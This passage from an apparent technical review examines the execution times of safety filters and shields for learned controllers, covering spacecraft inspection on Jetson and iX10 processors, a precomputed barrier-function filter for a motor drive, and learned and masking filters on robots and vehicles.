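| Discrete-time, 1 s, tolerance 10⁻⁴ | 9.42 | 155 | 47,860 |
| Discrete-time, 10 s, tolerance 10⁻⁴ | 14.9 | 448 | 60,000 |

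### Where the time goes

The explicit and implicit filters both solve for three thruster forces, so the difference in their computation times comes from the implicit filter's simulation and the constraints it adds. Subtracting the explicit filter's time from the implicit filter's leaves about 0.21 milliseconds per predicted state with two states and 0.27 with 20. This extra time grows slightly faster than the number of states, perhaps because the QP also becomes larger. If all six constraints apply at every predicted state, 20 states produce 120 constraints.

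Using only two predicted states makes the implicit filter ten times as fast but leaves 10 seconds between them. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) set the speed limit for the same task at 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance. At 20 metres, the limit is 0.24 metres per second, so the spacecraft can travel 2.4 metres between predicted states. A designer who uses such long steps needs a margin for that movement.

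The discrete-time filter usually takes about as long as the implicit one with 20 states, but its nonlinear solver sometimes fails to finish within the researchers' 60-second limit. A smaller tolerance takes longer because it requires a more precise solution. The researchers think computation takes longer with 10-second steps because a state 10 seconds ahead is less likely to be safe, which makes a safe action harder to find.

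Such failures are rare, since the mean and standard deviation imply that fewer than one call in 200 can have reached the 60-second limit in any of the safe-state tests above. But at ten calls per second, even one failure in 1,000 calls would stall the shield about every 100 seconds. If the spacecraft coasts directly towards the other one at 0.24 metres per second, it covers 14 metres during a 60-second stall. The two collide in this task when their centres are 10 metres apart, so a stall that begins at 20 metres could end in a collision. A much shorter time limit and a failsafe action could prevent this.

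### Can the filters run ten times a second?

Dunlap and colleagues estimate that the inspection task requires at most ten control cycles per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each cycle. They conclude from the longest observed times that every filter except the discrete-time one can run at this rate on all four processors.

The iX10 results support this conclusion, since no run with an explicit or implicit filter took longer than 9.9 milliseconds, with or without the policy. The Jetson boards also stayed well below the 100-millisecond limit in the safe states, but two of their longest times in the other group of states exceeded it.

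On the Orin Nano, the explicit filter typically took 4.4 milliseconds, but one run took 147.7 milliseconds and missed the deadline. The mean and standard deviation show that none of the other 999 runs exceeded 100 milliseconds. The paper doesn't give a cause, but the operating system may have interrupted the program, since a QP with three variables and so few constraints should not need that long.

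The results table for the AGX Xavier lists a maximum of 542.7 milliseconds for the implicit filter with two predicted states, but this row is probably mislabelled. Its shortest time, 12.8 milliseconds, is longer than the same filter's longest time in safe states, 10.9 milliseconds. The whole row closely resembles the one for the discrete-time filter with 10-second steps, which has a maximum of 578.7 milliseconds. When the researchers ran the implicit filter together with the policy on the same board, the filter never took more than 8.5 milliseconds.

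The conclusion is correct for safe states, but one measured run contradicts it for unsafe ones. Although a working shield should keep the spacecraft in safe states, a strong disturbance could push it out, and the shield would then have to respond on time. For this spacecraft, being 48 milliseconds late matters little, because it moves only about a centimetre in that time at 0.24 metres per second, and the policy chose a new action only every 10 seconds during training.

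Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) overstate these results in a later summary, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, where they write that most of the filters had maximum times "well below 2 milliseconds" on both types of processor. On the Jetson boards, every filter had a maximum above 4 milliseconds. On the iX10, the explicit filter and the implicit one with two states stayed below 2 milliseconds, although the explicit filter reached 1.998 milliseconds in one test with the policy. They also mention 14 safety constraints, including limits on temperature and battery charge, but the timing study covered only six.

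Neither publication gives times for radiation-hardened processors, which long missions require. Hobbs and colleagues note that these are often a decade or more behind ordinary ones. If such a processor took 100 times as long as the iX10 for every operation, a typical run of the explicit filter would take about 12 milliseconds, but its longest run with the policy would take about 200 milliseconds and miss the deadline. Even a typical run of the implicit filter with 20 states would take 560 milliseconds. Newer hardware may reduce this problem. According to *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026), NASA intends its next spaceflight processor to have at least 100 times the capacity of current ones.

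### Why the iX10 looks so much faster

The times for the Jetson boards are much longer than those for the iX10, but the software differed as well as the processor. On the Jetson boards, the researchers ran Python programs that exchanged data through the robotics software ROS 2. On the iX10, they used C++, different solvers and simple scripts to pass the data. The following interquartile means, in milliseconds, are for safe states.

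| | AGX Orin | AGX Xavier | Orin Nano | iX10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1.19 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.025 |
| Explicit filter | 2.75 | 6.78 | 4.36 | 0.118 |
| Implicit, 2 predicted states | 6.11 | 8.15 | 5.64 | 0.547 |
| Implicit, 20 predicted states | 12.57 | 21.97 | 17.35 | 5.60 |

The iX10 is 23 times as fast as the AGX Orin for the explicit filter, but only 2.2 times as fast for the implicit filter with 20 states. Going from 2 to 20 predicted states adds 6.5 milliseconds on the AGX Orin and 5.1 on the iX10, so the simulation itself takes about as long on both set-ups. Most of the gap for the explicit filter must therefore come from work that doesn't grow with the size of the problem, such as passing messages and starting Python functions.

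This overhead also shrinks the relative difference in runtime between safety filters. On the AGX Orin, the implicit filter with 20 states takes 4.6 times as long as the explicit one, close to the factor of 4.1 for projection in the docking simulation. On the iX10, which has less overhead, the implicit filter takes 48 times as long as the explicit one.

The first run of the neural network includes a one-time compilation, which took up to 0.79 milliseconds on the iX10, about 30 times as long as a normal run. A designer can avoid this delay by running the network once before the machine starts to move.

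### How the policy affects the shield's time

A filter can run faster with the policy than with random actions, even when the time includes evaluating the policy network. On the AGX Orin, the discrete-time filter with 10-second steps took 21.8 milliseconds for random actions but only 9.5 milliseconds with the policy. The researchers explain that the policy proposes safe actions more often, so the solver finds a solution sooner. With the explicit filter on the iX10, the combined time was 0.144 milliseconds, about the sum of 0.025 for the policy and 0.118 for the filter.

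With the nonlinear solver, the choice of policy can also determine whether the shield meets its deadline. The researchers trained two policies for the task, one with six inputs and one with 11, which also include the angle of the Sun and the direction of the nearest uninspected points. On the iX10, the discrete-time filter took at most 62 milliseconds with the 11-input policy. With the six-input policy, the filter's longest run took more than a second in every configuration and reached the 60-second limit in three of them.

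If the researchers had tested only the 11-input policy, the discrete-time filter would have appeared fast enough on this processor. Engineers can change the agent without repeating a shield's safety verification, but they may have to repeat the timing tests if the solver's running time has no proven upper limit.

### What a longest observed time can show

Even a test with no late runs leaves considerable uncertainty about how often calls will be late. If 10,000 independent runs all finish in time, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 calls will be late, which is about 11 an hour at ten calls per second. With 1,000 runs, as on the Jetson boards, the limit is about 108 an hour.

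This calculation also assumes that the test states and actions resemble those of the real mission. In flight, each state is close to the previous one, so if the solver is slow in one state, it may be slow for several control periods in a row. Dunlap and colleagues report the longest observed time because the worst-case execution time is often unknown or hard to derive.

### A precomputed filter for a motor drive

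An electric motor drive allows far less time than a spacecraft. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) describe a projection filter they built for a motor whose controller sets new voltages every 150 microseconds. They report a worst-case execution time of 28.04 microseconds, or 19 per cent of the control period, which leaves the rest for measuring the currents and applying the voltages.

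The state consists of two motor currents and the action of two voltages. The researchers first compute a control invariant set offline and write it as half-spaces {s : Cs ≤ 1}, with the origin inside. The largest entry of Cs, written γ(s), measures how close the state is to the boundary. It is 0 at the origin and 1 on the boundary, so

h(s) = 1 − γ(s)

is positive inside the set. The researchers prove that this function is a valid CBF for any convex control invariant set that contains the origin in its interior. A designer who already has such a set therefore doesn't need to search for a barrier function.

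Inside the set, the filter requires the next state to satisfy h(next) ≥ (1 − ρ)h(s), where the designer chooses ρ between 0 and 1. A smaller ρ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. Suppose the currents are 80 per cent of the way to the boundary, so h = 0.2. They may reach the boundary in the next control period if ρ = 1, but only 84 per cent if ρ = 0.2, because h must then stay at or above 0.16.

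For a linear model with next state As + Bu, this condition becomes

C(As + Bu) ≤ (1 − (1 − ρ)h(s))1

The final 1 is again a vector of ones, and the coefficients of u never change. Only the state, the proposed voltages and h(s) change between control periods, so the researchers can solve the QP offline for all possible values of these quantities. Each set of active constraints corresponds to one region of values, within which the solution is a linear function of the quantities plus a constant. The motor problem has 127 regions.

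Online, the filter only has to find the current region and evaluate its formula. When the car may coast or brake but not accelerate, the equivalent law has two regions. The shield leaves a proposed acceleration unchanged if it is at most 0 and otherwise executes 0. The formulas by Mestres and colleagues use the same idea, but their coefficients can change with the state, so they still need a solver whenever the active constraints change.

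The average time on the motor's control computer was between 14.5 and 23.7 microseconds, depending on ρ. The limit of 28.04 microseconds covers all 127 regions, including those that the motor didn't enter during the test, so it is stronger evidence than the longest observed time. But the paper doesn't explain how the researchers converted the longest search into microseconds, or state whether they allowed for interruptions and memory delays. The exact analysis of the pendulum controller explicitly accounted for both effects.

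The experiment used a sudden change in the desired voltages instead of a learned policy. The filter takes the proposed voltages as an input, so the limit holds for any controller whose voltages lie within the range of the offline solution. Retraining an agent would therefore not change the limit, but changing the motor's speed might, because the linear model assumes a constant 1,000 revolutions per minute.

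### From microseconds to milliseconds

The precomputed solution is practical partly because the motor model has only two state dimensions. Wabersich and colleagues also simulated a chain of five inverted pendulums with ten state dimensions and five inputs. A standard method for computing the invariant set as half-spaces had not finished after 24 hours. They computed a zonotope with 50 generators instead, which took about a second, but the online QP had 55 variables and took 3.4 milliseconds on average to solve. That is about 120 times the motor filter's limit but well within the pendulums' control period of 100 milliseconds.

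In one simulation, a car had to stay in its lane, and a predictive controller with a horizon of 80 steps defined the safe set. The exact filter took 5.95 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period. Replacing the exact barrier function with a neural network reduced this only to 5.47 milliseconds. A single evaluation of the network was 128 times as fast as an exact one, but the saving was small because the program evaluated the network for 128 possible steering angles. The network also weakens the safety guarantee, since its errors can let the car leave the safe set slightly.

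### Learned filters on robots

In tests on a small ground robot, *ORN-CBF* (2025) used a neural network to estimate a barrier function from sensor observations. The filter ran on the robot's own computer 200 times per second, or once every 5 milliseconds, which was ten times as often as the planner whose actions it corrected. The method also controlled a Crazyflie drone, but a separate computer did the calculations, so this test doesn't show that the drone's own processor could run the filter.

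*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that a delivery robot completed all its hardware trials with this filter. In a representative run, the barrier value briefly became negative, so the robot had left the filter's safe set, but it recovered without a collision. The modeled obstacles were larger than the real ones, which left some room for error. A rate of 200 updates per second doesn't show how long the slowest update took.

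In *Shield-Loco* (2026), a filter chooses where a four-legged robot may put its feet, and a learned policy moves the legs. The policy runs 50 times per second and doesn't wait for the filter. If the filter is slow, the policy keeps following the latest plan, so the robot doesn't fall over, but it could step on an object that has moved since the plan was made. The filter ran on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, so its speed on a processor that the robot could carry may be quite different.

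### Replacement and masking on a machine

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), a replacement shield compares every link of a robot arm with every part of a nearby person's body in every time interval of the planned motion. The framework encloses links and body parts in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) because overlap between capsules is easy to test. With 20 intervals, six links and 15 body parts, the shield makes 1,800 comparisons, which would take 1.8 milliseconds at one microsecond each.

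Some replacement shields run several such checks in each control period. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that model predictive shielding tests one fixed time for switching to the backup controller, while a method called gatekeeper may test many. If one simulation takes 5 milliseconds, testing ten switching times takes up to 50 milliseconds. Testing several switching times may let the agent stay in control for longer.

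*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that most masking studies use simulators unrelated to driving, such as video games, or masks that ignore the vehicle's current state. Their times are of little use for estimating how long it takes to compute masks that depend on predicted motion. The survey also describes a driving mask that rejects lane changes that would intersect the predicted positions of other vehicles. When no safe action remains, adaptive cruise control takes over, so the longest step includes computing the full mask and running the fallback.

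The iX10 measurements allow a rough estimate of how long masking would take on the inspection spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that an agent with a fixed set of thrust levels suits this task better than one with continuous thrust. With 11 levels for each of three thrusters, there are 1,331 actions. Running the complete explicit filter for each one would take about 157 milliseconds and miss the 100-millisecond deadline. The six linear inequalities are the same for every action in a given state, so the shield can compute them once. Testing an action then takes only 18 multiplications, and the whole mask takes about 24,000 multiplications, or 0.024 milliseconds at a billion operations per second.
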